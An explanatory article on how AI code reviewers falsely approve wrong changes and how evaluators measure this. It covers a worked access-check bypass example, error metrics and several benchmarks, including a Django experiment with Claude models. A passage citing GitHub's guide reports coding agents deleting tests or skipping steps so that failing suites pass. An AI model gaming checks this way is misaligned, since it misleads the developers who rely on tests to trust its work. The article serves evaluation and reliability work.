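# How AI code reviewers approve wrong changes, and which checks reduce it

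## What a code reviewer decides, and what counts as a false approval

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it joins the team's shared code. The reviewer looks for mistakes, asks questions, and either approves the change or sends it back. Many companies now give part of this work to an AI reviewer, which is a language model, with or without tools, that comments on a proposed change or decides whether to approve it. An AI reviewer sometimes approves a wrong change, which is called a false approval. This can happen without anyone trying to deceive the reviewer. For example, the code may read well and pass its tests, but the reviewer has misunderstood which lines run or what the surrounding code does.

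The question of what a code reviewer decides has become pressing because language models also write much of the code under review. The software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that the hard part has moved from writing code to deciding whether to trust it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of review from blog posts and Reddit threads, and similarly concludes that review is where a team controls what coding agents do to its software. The practitioners in those posts and threads disagree sharply about whether a person still has to do the review. Review also spreads knowledge through a team and trains newcomers, but its most basic purpose is to tell right changes from wrong ones, and a false approval is a failure to do that.

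### From proposal to merge

On GitHub, a developer edits a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and then opens a pull request (called a merge request on GitLab) to propose merging the branch into the main code. The site displays the diff, which shows the lines added and removed, usually with a few unchanged lines around them. Most projects also run their automated tests at this point. Reviewers then read the diff, comment on particular lines and suggest edits.

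GitHub defines three decisions, and a reviewer must pick one when submitting a review. "Comment" leaves feedback without taking a position, "Approve" signals that the change is ready to merge, and "Request changes" flags something the author should address first.

A project's settings determine whether a reviewer's decision can block a merge. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, a request for changes is only informational unless an administrator has set a rule requiring review before merging. Under such a rule, a request for changes from someone with write access blocks the merge until that person approves. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests, but owners and administrators can merge without any approval. A project can also choose to cancel an approval when the author pushes new code, since the reviewer approved an earlier version.

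### What an AI reviewer looks like

The simplest AI code reviewer is a script that pastes the diff into a prompt and asks a model for bugs in a single call. Engineers at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare tried this early on. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the model made vague suggestions, flagged syntax errors that did not exist, and advised adding error handling to functions that already had it. The last mistake is to be expected when a model sees only the changed lines and must guess at the rest.

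In agentic review, the model searches and reads the repository over several steps, and sometimes runs code. Cloudflare's current system starts up to seven specialised reviewers, covering areas such as security, performance and documentation, and each can read source files and search the codebase. A coordinating model then merges duplicate reports, drops weak ones, and reads the source itself to check uncertain ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a similar service that includes a step to check each candidate problem against the code's behaviour.

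Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes tiers of Copilot code review in which several AI reviewers read one change and another checks their findings. The checking reviewer can open files outside the change. In GitHub's example, one reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing, but a separate file showed that the app already handled missing products, which gave Copilot a reason to drop the warning.

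People also call an AI reviewer a gate when the project blocks a change from merging until the reviewer approves it. A gate can use either a single model call or an agent. Cloudflare's system uses an agent, and a critical finding blocks the merge unless a human reviewer overrides it by writing "break glass" in a comment.

### Why a comment is not a verdict

A finding is a specific problem that a reviewer reports. A verdict is the reviewer's decision to approve or reject the change as a whole. Products use quite different rules to turn findings into a verdict.

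In GitHub's code-quality gate, an administrator sets a minimum severity, and any finding at or above it blocks the merge until someone fixes or dismisses it. Anthropic lets customers set their own rule. Its reviewer's findings neither approve nor block a change, and its check always ends as "neutral", but it publishes the number of findings at each severity, which a team's own script can read and act on. Under either kind of rule, a change with no findings passes, so any problem the reviewer missed gets through by default.

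Cloudflare's rubric is more lenient. Its coordinator approves a change that has no findings, only minor suggestions, or some warnings that don't put production at risk. It withdraws approval when several warnings together suggest a pattern of risk. Cloudflare says "the bias is explicitly toward approval", so a single warning in an otherwise clean change does not block it. If that warning describes a real bug that makes the change wrong, the review contains both a correct finding and a false approval, and an evaluation that counts only findings will score it as a success.

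Cloudflare also ties verdicts to the status of its written engineering standards, so the same problem can lead to different verdicts. If the company has approved a standard but does not yet enforce it, the reviewer responds to a breach with a recommendation. Once the company enforces the standard, the reviewer withholds approval or blocks the merge when a change fails a "MUST" requirement.

In 2025, GitHub told users that Copilot always left a "Comment" review, which neither counted toward required approvals nor blocked a merge. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced in the changelog entry *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* that Copilot can submit an approval that counts toward a repository's required approvals. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can control it for an enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, and can limit it to certain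 file paths. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, and someone must then ask it for a new review.

The same announcement introduced an "approval assessment", a statement in every Copilot review that the change is or is not ready to approve. GitHub says the assessment does not by itself count toward merge requirements, so the harm from a wrong one depends on whether a person believes it.

### A check that is still there but does not run

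An invented example shows how a sensible-looking change can deserve rejection. A function takes a user and the number of a report, checks that the user may see the report, builds it and returns it. Building is slow, so a developer proposes to keep finished reports in a cache, a store of earlier results:

```diff
 def get_report(user, report_id):
+    cached = cache.get(report_id)
+    if cached is not None:
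+        return cached
     if not can_view(user, report_id):
         raise PermissionError("no access")
     report = build_report(report_id)
+    cache.set(report_id, report)
     return report
```

The plus signs mark new lines. After the merge the function would look like this, with line numbers for reference:

```text
1  def get_report(user, report_id):
2      cached = cache.get(report_id)
3      if cached is not None:
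4          return cached
5      if not can_view(user, report_id):
6          raise PermissionError("no access")
7      report = build_report(report_id)
8      cache.set(report_id, report)
9      return report
```

A reviewer scans the diff for the access check, finds it intact, and approves a change that lets people without access read cached reports. Suppose Alice, who has access to report 17, asks for it on Monday. The function checks her access, builds the report and caches it. On Tuesday Bob, who has no access, asks for the same report. The function finds it in the cache and returns it at line 4 without checking his access.

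Three terms make the mistake precise. Control flow is the order in which statements run, including branches, loops, early returns and exceptions. The new function has three ordinary routes through it:

| Situation | Lines that run | Access check |
|---|---|---|
| Report is in the cache | 2, 3, 4 | does not run |
| Not in the cache, user lacks access | 2, 3, 5, 6 | runs and refuses |
| Not in the cache, user has access | 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 9 | runs and allows |

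Reachability is whether, and under what conditions, a run of the program can get to a given line. The check on line 5 is reachable only when the cache holds no copy of the report. So a reviewer who asks whether the check can still run will correctly conclude that it can.

The function needs a stricter relation, called dominance. Line A dominates line B if every path from the start of the function to B passes through A. Before the change, the check dominated the only line that returned a report. After the change, the check on line 5 still dominates the return on line 9, but not the return on line 4, because the path through lines 2, 3 and 4 skips the check. Moving the check above the cache lookup would fix this, because the check would then dominate both returns. Storing a separate copy for each user would be a weaker fix. It would keep Bob out, but if Alice lost her access on Wednesday, she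 could still read her cached copy.

This assumes that no other code checks access first. If every caller already did, the early return would expose nothing. A reviewer can't tell from the diff whether they do, because the callers are in other files.

### Why passing tests do not settle it

Suppose the project has two tests for this function, each starting with an empty cache. The first checks that a user with access gets the report, and the second checks that a user without access gets an error. Both pass before and after the change because the function never finds anything in the cache during either test.

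The developer might add a third test, in which Alice asks twice and receives the same report both times. Now the tests run every line of the function and take every branch in both directions, so a tool that measures test coverage would report 100 per cent. The bug is still there. To expose it, a test has to combine two particular events in order, a request from someone with access and then one from someone without:

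```python
def test_cached_report_still_needs_access():
    get_report(alice, 17)
    with pytest.raises(PermissionError):
        get_report(bob, 17)
```

A developer who had thought of this test would probably not have written the bug.

GitHub's engineers warn of the same kind of error in code that AI agents write. @IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026), a Japanese trade-press account of GitHub's guide for reviewers, describes code that compiles and passes every test but is still wrong, for example because a permission check is missing from a branch that the tests never reach. The guide also warns that agents sometimes get a failing suite to pass by deleting tests or skipping steps, which makes a pass even weaker evidence that the code is correct.

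A plausible but wrong change reads well and passes the available tests but does not do what it should. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives a rough measure of how common these changes are, using patches (small code changes) from 39 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that pairs real GitHub issues with tests. Of the 14,446 patches that passed the benchmark's own tests, a stricter set of tests rejected 2,682, or 18.6 per cent. Some of those rejections are debatable, because the stricter tests derive from the official fix and can require more than the issue described.

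### Three ways to approve the same bug

A false approval of the cache change could come about in three different ways.

The reviewer may never have detected the defect. It treats the change as caching work and checks how long entries should live and whether the data could go stale, but it doesn't check access.

The reviewer may find the relevant code but misread it. For example, it looks for the access check, sees it among the unchanged lines of the diff, and writes that access control is preserved, but it has misread the control flow. Tracing the path to line 4 would have helped, but a reminder to think about security would not, because the reviewer was already checking access control.

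A reviewer may also see the defect but judge it unimportant. For example, it may comment that cache hits skip the access check, assume that the callers handle this, and approve the change. This reviewer didn't need more code to find the bug. The error was in its decision, or in the rule that turned the finding into a verdict. If the callers do check access, the approval was correct.

AI reviewers often notice a defect and approve the patch anyway, at least in the case of the three Claude models that Shen and colleagues tested. Each model reviewed 90 patches to Django, a Python web framework, at three effort settings. By the study's corrected labels, 55 of the patches were wrong, and the reviewers accepted a wrong patch 290 times, which the paper calls "false success". The written feedback named the defect that made the patch wrong in 111 of those 290 reviews, named it in part in 64 more,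 and raised no concerns in 106.

The 106 silent reviews are harder to interpret, because a reviewer that never examined the patch and one that examined it but misread it would both report nothing. The first explanation seems more likely for six wrong patches that Claude Opus 5.5 accepted at the lowest effort setting without producing any reasoning before its answer.

Language models sorted the feedback, and no person checked the results. Some of the 111 decisions may also have been sound. A model compared each of the 55 wrong patches with its issue and judged that, for 32 of them, the failing test checked behaviour the issue did not require. A reviewer that described such a defect and still passed the patch may have read the issue correctly.

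## How false approvals are measured

Evaluators measure false approvals by giving a reviewer code changes already labeled right or wrong and comparing each verdict with the label. Good labels are hard to get. Many published benchmarks also don't require a verdict and score the reviewer's comments instead.

### Counting the two kinds of error

Take an invented reviewer that decides on 600 changes, 100 of which are wrong:

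| | Wrong change | Correct change |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approves | 40 (false approvals) | 475 |
| Reviewer rejects | 60 | 25 (false alarms) |

The common measures all come from these four counts:

| Measure | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|
| False approval rate | wrong changes approved ÷ all wrong changes | 40/100 = 40% |
| False alarm rate | correct changes rejected ÷ all correct changes | 25/500 = 5% |
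| Recall | wrong changes rejected ÷ all wrong changes | 60/100 = 60% |
| Precision | wrong changes rejected ÷ all rejected changes | 60/85 = 70.6% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.65 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and the share of correct changes approved | (60% + 95%)/2 = 77.5% |
| Youden's J | 1 − false approval rate − false alarm rate | 0.55 |

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor summary. This reviewer gets 535 of 600 right, or 89.2 per cent, but a reviewer that approved everything would get 83.3 per cent while catching nothing. That reviewer's balanced accuracy would be 50 per cent and its J would be 0. (J is just twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so the two always rank reviewers in the same order.)

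Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the rates of false approvals and false alarms. Shen and colleagues used it to summarise their Django experiment, but they note that false approvals are usually worse than false alarms when a reviewer is used as a gate, and suggest that future studies choose a weighting in advance.

### Two opposite meanings of "false positive"

Some papers use "false positive" for a false approval, and others use it for a false alarm. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a wrong patch that passes the tests, because it counts a pass as a positive. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) counts a reported bug as a positive, so a false positive there is a reviewer's finding that matches no known bug. A claim that a check halves false positives could therefore refer to either error, and the reader has to look up the definition.

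Benchmarks that score a reviewer's findings can count the known bugs it reported, the ones it missed, and the reports that match no known bug. But nobody can list all the non-problems the reviewer rightly left alone, so there is no count of true negatives. Without that count, these benchmarks report precision, recall and F1 but no false alarm rate. They also can't show whether the reviewer would have approved the change.

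### The effect of the base rate

The hypothetical reviewer catches 60 per cent of wrong changes. Before review, 83.3 per cent of the changes were correct. Of the 515 changes it approves, 475 are correct, or 92.2 per cent. Review therefore cuts the share of wrong changes by more than half, but about one in 13 approved changes is still wrong.

In general, if *w* is the share of incoming changes that are wrong, *f* the false approval rate and *a* the false alarm rate:

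```text
                               (1 − w)(1 − a)
correct share of approvals = --------------------
                             (1 − w)(1 − a) + w·f
```

The same reviewer looks quite different in projects with more or fewer wrong changes:

| Wrong changes coming in | Correct before review | Correct among approvals | Precision of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 98.0% | 99.1% | 19.7% |
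| 1 in 6 | 83.3% | 92.2% | 70.6% |
| 1 in 2 | 50.0% | 70.4% | 92.3% |

Precision, the share of a reviewer's rejections that are correct, is hard to interpret without knowing the share of wrong changes in the test set. On a benchmark where half the changes are wrong, nearly all of the reviewer's rejections would be correct, but in a project where wrong changes are rare, four out of five would be false alarms, and developers might well start ignoring them.

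### Comparing two reviewers on the same changes

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new review protocol approves fewer wrong changes than the old one. It should run both on the same changes, because some bugs are much harder to see than others, and an unlucky draw of hard bugs could otherwise make the better protocol look worse. Here is an invented result for 60 wrong changes:

| | New protocol rejects | New protocol approves |
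|---|---|---|
| Old protocol rejects | 28 | 2 |
| Old protocol approves | 12 | 18 |

The old protocol approved 30 wrong changes and the new one approved 20. On 46 changes they agreed, and those give no evidence about which is better. The exact McNemar test looks only at the other 14. If the protocols were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of 12 or more heads in 14 tosses is:

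```text
(91 + 14 + 1) / 16,384 = 0.0065
```

The numbers on top are how many ways there are to get 12, 13 and 14 heads in 14 tosses, and 16,384, or 2 to the power of 14, is the total number of possible outcomes. The fraction is a one-sided p-value, the chance of a result at least this favourable to the new protocol if there were no real difference. If the team had treated the results as two separate samples of 60, the usual test for comparing proportions would have given about 0.032. If the new protocol had caught the same 12 but missed seven that the old one caught, the McNemar p-value would be about 0.18.

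A protocol that rejected every change would make no false approvals, so researchers also have to compare false alarms on correct changes. Shen and colleagues set limits on false alarms before their main run with Claude Opus 5.5.

### Human comments as labels

These measurements assume that the labels are right. Many older benchmarks treat human comments on a pull request as the correct answer and score a model by how closely its text resembles them. BLEU, a common similarity score, counts the short word sequences that two texts share. But human comments vary a lot in relevance and coverage, and if the human reviewer missed a bug, a model that finds it gets no credit.

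*Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well text similarity tracks the content of a review. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini had almost identical scores on BLEU, a measure of text similarity (11.50 and 11.56), but they scored 34.23 and 26.74 on a checklist of points that a good review should raise.

The checklist of points a reviewer should raise comes from comparing two versions of the same change. A language model reads a real pull request and writes an instruction describing its purpose. A model then writes its own version of the change from that instruction and the original code. The differences between this version and the code the project merged become the checklist. The weakness of this method is that a model's version can differ from the merged code without being wrong, and the checklists include matters such as naming conventions.

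The Sphinx benchmark has 2,500 pull requests in five programming languages, with 450 "buggy" and 50 bug-free examples in each. Every pull request changes a single file. A language model judges which checklist points each review covers. Average checklist coverage makes up 90 per cent of the final score, and correctly making no comment on the bug-free examples makes up the other 10 per cent. A reviewer that always answered "no comment" would therefore score 10 out of 100. Unlike many benchmarks of this kind, Sphinx tests for false alarms, but a reviewer that raised one on every bug-free example would lose only 10 points out of 100.

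GPT-4.1 did best among the models without special training, and a version of GPT-4o that Zhang and colleagues trained on their own data scored 41.12. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores don't show what current models can do.

### Injected bugs

Evaluators can test AI reviewers by putting bugs into working code, so they know exactly where each bug is. Kumar and colleagues wrote 13 rules for injecting bugs, such as removing a null check or shifting a loop boundary by one, and applied them to eight code templates to make 100 samples. They added 50 real bug-fix pull requests from eight open-source projects and tested five models. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 score of 0.847 on the injected bugs and 0.066 on the real ones.

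Injected bugs are clearly easier to catch than real ones, but differences in diff size may explain part of the drop in performance on real bugs. The median injected sample had 5 changed lines, while the median real one had 117. Kumar and colleagues conclude that diff size is the dominant predictor of performance, but their data can hardly separate size from realism, because no injected sample was longer than 40 lines and their size groups imply that only two real ones were under 50.

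The labels for the real samples are also unreliable. A script extracted them from the fixes, treating each removed or changed block of code as the location of a bug, and no person checked the results. The paper also describes the real samples as the pull requests that fixed the bugs. If the models saw these diffs in the normal direction, from old code to new, the bug was in the lines being removed, and a reviewer that correctly raised no complaint about a good fix would be scored as having missed the bug.

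The paper's main result is that Haiku beat the larger and more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6, with an F1 of 0.365 against 0.343 on all 150 samples. The ranking depends on the measure. Haiku reported more bugs and found more of the known ones, but Sonnet's findings were correct more often, and Sonnet scored higher when Kumar and colleagues weighted bugs by severity (0.543 to 0.485). Haiku also won on a separate benchmark of 50 pull requests with human-curated comments, from the company Martian. In a table on combining models, pooling Haiku's findings with another model's lowers recall from 0.293 to 0.226 or less, which is impossible because adding findings can't make a reviewer miss more bugs. This is a reason for some caution about the smaller differences in the paper.

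### Bugs traced from later fixes

Another approach is to take a fixed bug and find the change that introduced it. To build *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) start from SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real issues from Python projects with their official fixes and tests. They run `git blame` on the lines that each fix removed to find the commit that last changed each line, then look up the pull request behind that commit. They keep a bug only if this search leads to a single pull request and a language model judges that more careful review might have prevented the bug. This leaves 584 pull requests, each with one known bug. A subset of 174 comes from SWE-bench Verified.

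The bugs are real, but they can be traced to the wrong change. The last commit to touch a line may only have reformatted it, or may have been correct until someone changed other code. One example in the follow-up paper looks like such a case. Django could crash when deleting a database index because its search for the index also matched unique constraints. A reviewer of the traced pull request objected to set literals and dictionary comprehensions "used throughout this PR", which suggests that the pull request was mostly a syntax clean-up. If so, it would be unfair to count the bug against someone who reviewed that pull request.

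The follow-up, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, keeps the 584 pull requests and reports two measures:

```text
known-defect detection rate = pull requests where some comment
                              identifies the known bug
                              ÷ all pull requests

usefulness rate = (comments on the known bug + other valid suggestions)
                  ÷ all comments
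```

One study used 174 verified examples to test the commercial product Gemini Code Assist and four models, each in two set-ups without tools. The best reviewers, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, detected about a third of the known bugs. Gemini Code Assist detected 8.1 per cent, even though 78.0 per cent of its comments counted as useful. Asking developers whether its comments are helpful would therefore give a misleading picture of how many bugs it misses.

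These reviewers gave no verdicts, so detecting a third of the bugs doesn't imply a false approval rate of two thirds. Every pull request in the set has a known bug, so false alarms on clean ones can't be measured. The figures in the first CR-Bench paper imply that its single-pass GPT-5.2 reviewer wrote roughly 7.6 comments per pull request. A gate that rejected any pull request with a comment would probably have rejected almost all of them, whether or not the reviewer had found the known bug.

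### Stricter tests

Labels can also come from running the code. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 SWE-bench issues that people screened for fairness, and its tests come from the pull requests that fixed those issues. Developers write such tests to check their own fix, so a different fix can pass them and still be wrong.

Yu and colleagues built SWE-ABS, a two-stage method, to close these gaps. In the first stage, a language model writes new tests from the issue, the official fix and the existing tests. It also loosens tests that depend too closely on the official fix, such as those that require the exact wording of an error message. Program analysis then finds code in the same function or class that affects the changed lines or depends on them, and the model writes tests for any of that code the tests don't yet run.

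The second stage looks for wrong code that still passes the tests. A model writes "mutants", subtly altered versions of the official fix, and three models vote on whether each one behaves the same as the fix. If a mutant behaves differently but passes the tests, the system adds a test to reject it. If it behaves the same but fails, the system loosens the test that rejected it.

Shen and colleagues used these stricter tests to count plausible but wrong changes. Yu and colleagues' own count, across the 30 leading agents, found that the tests rejected 2,184 (19.78 per cent) of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The leading coding agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent.

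An example from Yu and colleagues shows why some of those rejections are debatable. Django has to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be a string. The official fix converts the password to a string first. Twenty-five patches leave out the conversion and fail a new test that uses a password of another type, such as an integer. But in Yu and colleagues' summary, the issue is only a request for a different way of starting the program and passing the password. Reasonable engineers could disagree about whether that requires support for numeric passwords.

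According to Shen and colleagues, SWE-ABS tried to remove such excess strictness by inspecting all 500 issues by hand and, in 53 of them, repairing tests that were too closely tied to the official fix. Shen and colleagues still changed 11 labels when they rechecked their 90 Django patches against written rules, eight from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong. Even the corrected labels rest largely on tests that may require more than the issue does, so a false approval rate based on them may include reasonable approvals.

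Shen and colleagues rechecked every label, including those that matched the reviewers' verdicts. Rechecking only the disputed labels, a flawed procedure that statisticians call discrepant analysis, could only have raised the reviewers' scores, because each correction would have turned an apparent mistake into a success.

### Using a model to match comments to bugs

Scoring a reviewer's comments on a benchmark requires deciding whether a comment such as "this may fail for empty input" describes the known bug. Kumar and colleagues use a script that accepts a finding if it names the right file, a compatible type of bug, and a place within five lines of the known one. Unclear cases go to Claude Opus 4.6, which can give full, half or no credit. The script settles about 70 per cent of cases without the model, but it doesn't check the explanation, so a comment that gives the wrong reason can still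 count as a hit.

In both CR-Bench papers, a judge model classifies every comment as a hit on the known bug, another valid suggestion, or noise. For the second paper, Pereira and colleagues gave the same comments from the single-pass GPT-5.2 reviewer to three judge models, each with three versions of the instructions. The usefulness rate ranged from 15.4 to 99.1 per cent, but the detection rate only from 21.8 to 31.0 per cent, presumably because recognising a particular bug is easier than deciding whether a remark is worth a developer's time.

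The main version of the instructions tells the judge to treat a comment as valid unless it is really annoying or unhelpful, which helps explain the very high usefulness figures. Human judgments aren't a firm standard either. When three experienced developers sorted 60 comments, each pair agreed on between 48 and 75 per cent of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the judges, matched the majority of the three on 71.7 per cent. Comparing two reviewers under the same judge is therefore safer than relying on either reviewer's absolute score.

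### Does pressing for more bugs add noise?

The first CR-Bench paper compares a reviewer that reads the diff once with one that uses Reflexion, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answer. After writing a review, the Reflexion reviewer gets it back with an instruction to look for bugs it missed. In the March 2026 results, this found more of the known bugs but made the comments much less useful on average. The second paper repeated the comparison with the same two models, and the trade-off disappeared. These are the percentages from each paper with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge:

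| Reviewer | Bugs found, first paper | Useful comments, first paper | Bugs found, second paper | Useful comments, second paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 27.0 | 83.6 | 26.4 | 81.7 |
| GPT-5.2, Reflexion | 32.8 | 66.1 | 32.2 | 89.5 |
| GPT-5-mini, single pass | 18.4 | 74.3 | 21.3 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5-mini, Reflexion | 27.6 | 47.7 | 28.2 | 78.5 |

The first paper's formulas imply that GPT-5.2's noisy comments over the 174 pull requests rose from roughly 220 to 380, while it found ten more bugs. For GPT-5-mini with Reflexion, more than half of all comments were noise.

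The two papers' results in the table nearly all match, except for the usefulness of the Reflexion comments. The single-pass reviewers' scores barely changed, so a change in how the Reflexion reviewer worked seems a more likely cause than a change in the judge, though this is only an inference from the numbers. In both papers, asking the reviewer to look again for bugs found more of them. This extra pass can clearly add noise, but the second paper suggests that it doesn't have to.

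### Answers the model may already know

SWE-bench uses public code, so a model may have seen the official fixes in its training data. Pereira and colleagues warn that this could inflate their detection rates. A model that remembers a bug report doesn't need to find the bug in the diff, and it would do worse on a company's private code.

Shen and colleagues measured how much of the official fixes Claude Opus 5.5 had memorised by giving it only the text of each issue, with no code or tools, and asking it to write the fix. It reproduced 67.0 per cent of the changed lines that didn't already appear in the issue, and for 38 of 67 issues it reproduced all of them. Nine of the issues fell into a different group in a second run, so a single run can't reliably show which fixes a model has memorised.

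Opus approved wrong patches more often when it fully recalled the official fix, so memory doesn't necessarily make a reviewer look better. It may have approved those patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, or their bugs may have been harder to spot.

### Vendors that score their own tools

Companies that sell AI reviewers also publish benchmarks. *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* (Jai, 2026), a survey for DeepSource, which also sells AI code review, found that every vendor with a published benchmark came first on its own. Greptile reported that its tool caught 82 per cent of the bugs in 50 pull requests from five projects. When its competitor Augment Code ran an evaluation on the same five projects, Greptile's tool scored 45 per cent.

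Chance alone is unlikely to explain that gap. With 50 pull requests, a result of 82 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 69 to 90 per cent. Augment described its dataset as an "expanded and corrected" version of Greptile's, so the two companies may have used different answer keys as well as different scoring rules. Either company could have made these choices in good faith and still favoured its own product. The width of the interval also means that a benchmark this small provides little evidence about which of two tools is better when they score ten points apart. Some academic benchmarks are about as small; *Pull Requests with Bugs*, for example, has 60 questions.

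Qodo's benchmark is larger, with 580 issues in 100 pull requests, but a language model invented and inserted the bugs. Qodo hasn't published the list of inserted bugs, so nobody else can check its reported F1 of 60.1 per cent.

DeepSource's benchmark uses 165 publicly recorded security vulnerabilities, and its judge model isn't told which tool wrote each review. Jai acknowledges that DeepSource ran the evaluation itself, that no outsider has verified it, and that it covers only security.

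Some of the research papers also have commercial ties. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* has three authors, one of whom works at VibeOps, which makes a code review platform. All five models in that comparison used the VibeOps production prompt. The Django experiment also has three authors, two of whom work at Trust My Bot, whose software puts an AI reviewer in front of every push. They registered their plan for the Opus part before the main run and published the data. They concluded that none of the settings they tested made a strong gate.

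## How often AI reviewers approve wrong changes

In a November 2026 experiment, AI reviewers approved between 45 and 78 per cent of wrong patches and rejected between 6 and 20 per cent of correct ones, depending on the model and its settings. In separate tests on short functions, however, models caught most of the bugs but rejected much of the correct code. The studies used different models, code and instructions, which probably explains most of the disagreement.

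### The Django experiment

The November figures come from the Django experiment by Shen and colleagues. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 (from most to least expensive) each reviewed the same 90 agent-written patches at low, medium and high effort, 810 reviews in total. The effort setting controls how much work a model does before it answers, including how long it reasons and how many tools it uses.

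Each reviewer received the text of the GitHub issue and a copy of the Django repository with the patch applied. It could read any file, run commands, and write and run its own tests. It had no internet access and couldn't see the official fix or the tests used to label the patches. Its instructions were to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. Remarks about style, security, performance or complexity could go in the feedback but weren't grounds for rejection.

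| Model and effort | Wrong patches approved (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Youden's J | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | 0.27 | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | 0.47 | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | 0.49 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | 0.29 | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | 0.31 | $0.027 |
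| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | 0.42 | $0.047 |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | 0.16 | $0.002 |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | 0.16 | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | 0.38 | $0.008 |

These rates are rough because the sample had only 55 wrong patches. The 95 per cent interval for Opus at high effort runs from about 33 to 58 per cent. The sample may also have been slightly too easy, because a bug in the label check wrongly removed three patches. All three models later reviewed those patches at every effort setting and approved them in all 27 reviews, though two of the three patches were wrong by the corrected labels.

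The researchers preregistered only the Opus part. They wrote a plan for Sonnet and Haiku but never filed it, and they replaced its hypotheses after seeing the data, so those results are exploratory. The label corrections also came after the reviews and departed from the registered plan. Under the original labels, Opus approved 72 per cent of wrong patches at low effort and 55 per cent at both medium and high effort. The two authors from Trust My Bot had a commercial reason to hope for better results.

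### The effect of effort

Opus improved mostly between low and medium effort. High effort caught 13 wrong patches that low effort had approved and missed only one that low effort had caught, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0009). Medium and high effort disagreed on three of the 55 wrong patches, few enough to meet the registered standard for calling medium as good as high. The researchers had predicted that medium would cost at least 30 per cent less than high, but it cost only 20 per cent less.

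Going from medium to high effort made more difference for Sonnet and Haiku. Haiku at high effort caught 16 wrong patches that it had approved at low effort, and missed one that it had caught at low effort. For Sonnet, the counts were 12 and 3, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. Haiku at high effort approved almost as few wrong patches as Opus at medium effort, for about a twelfth of the price, but the sample is too small to show whether the two are equally accurate.

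Every review in which a model did no reasoning before its verdict ended in approval. At low effort, Opus approved 12 correct patches this way, as well as the six wrong ones mentioned earlier. It also ran no tests in 23 of its 90 low-effort reviews. A reviewer that approves without checking will never reject a correct patch, so the low false alarm rate at low effort makes the reviews seem more careful than they were.

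Even the better settings would improve a project's code only modestly. About one in six Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests fail the stricter tests. At that rate, Opus at medium effort would raise the share of correct patches from 83.3 per cent before review to 90.9 per cent of those it approved.

### Defects that reviewers named and approved anyway

The reviewers named the defect in 111 of their 290 false approvals, and they raised some specific functional concern in 163. At high effort, naming the defect and approving the patch anyway became the most common way for Opus to make a false approval:

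| Opus reviews of the 55 wrong patches | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected, naming the defect | 12 | 21 | 22 |
| Rejected for a partly or wholly different reason | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Approved, naming the defect | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| Approved without fully naming it | 26 | 14 | 11 |

Opus named the defect in 23 reviews at low effort and 36 at high effort (the first and third rows combined). The extra effort seems to have helped it notice more defects, but it still approved 14 of the 36 patches whose defects it named.

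The prompt's rule for rejection may explain some of these approvals. Under that rule, a reviewer could describe a crash on an unusual input, decide that the issue didn't ask for that input to work, and approve the patch. The researchers didn't categorize the reasons for these approvals, so they can't say how many reviewers deliberately made this judgment.

A team could block any patch for which the reviewer reports a specific functional concern, even if the reviewer approves it. That rule would have stopped 163 of the 290 false approvals. It would also have blocked some correct patches, but the number is unknown because the researchers didn't categorize the feedback on correct patches that the reviewers approved.

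When the reviewers rejected a wrong patch, they usually did so for the right reason. Across all three models, 146 of the 205 rejections described the tested defect and another 23 described part of it. Some of the remaining 36 may have described a different but real problem.

### Memory of the official fix

Opus's tendency to approve more wrong patches when it fully recalled the official fix held at every effort setting:

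| Wrong patches approved by Opus | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix fully recalled (28 patches) | 79% | 64% | 57% |
| Fix partly recalled (26 patches) | 54% | 27% | 31% |

Models classifying the 270 Opus reviews flagged 107 in which memory of the fix seemed decisive in the reasoning or appeared in the final explanation. Opus approved 34 of 48 wrong patches (71%) in the flagged reviews, compared with 54 of 117 (46%) in the others.

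Neither comparison shows that memory caused the approvals, since the remembered issues may be harder to review. The coders were copies of Opus, and the researchers didn't test Sonnet's or Haiku's memory.

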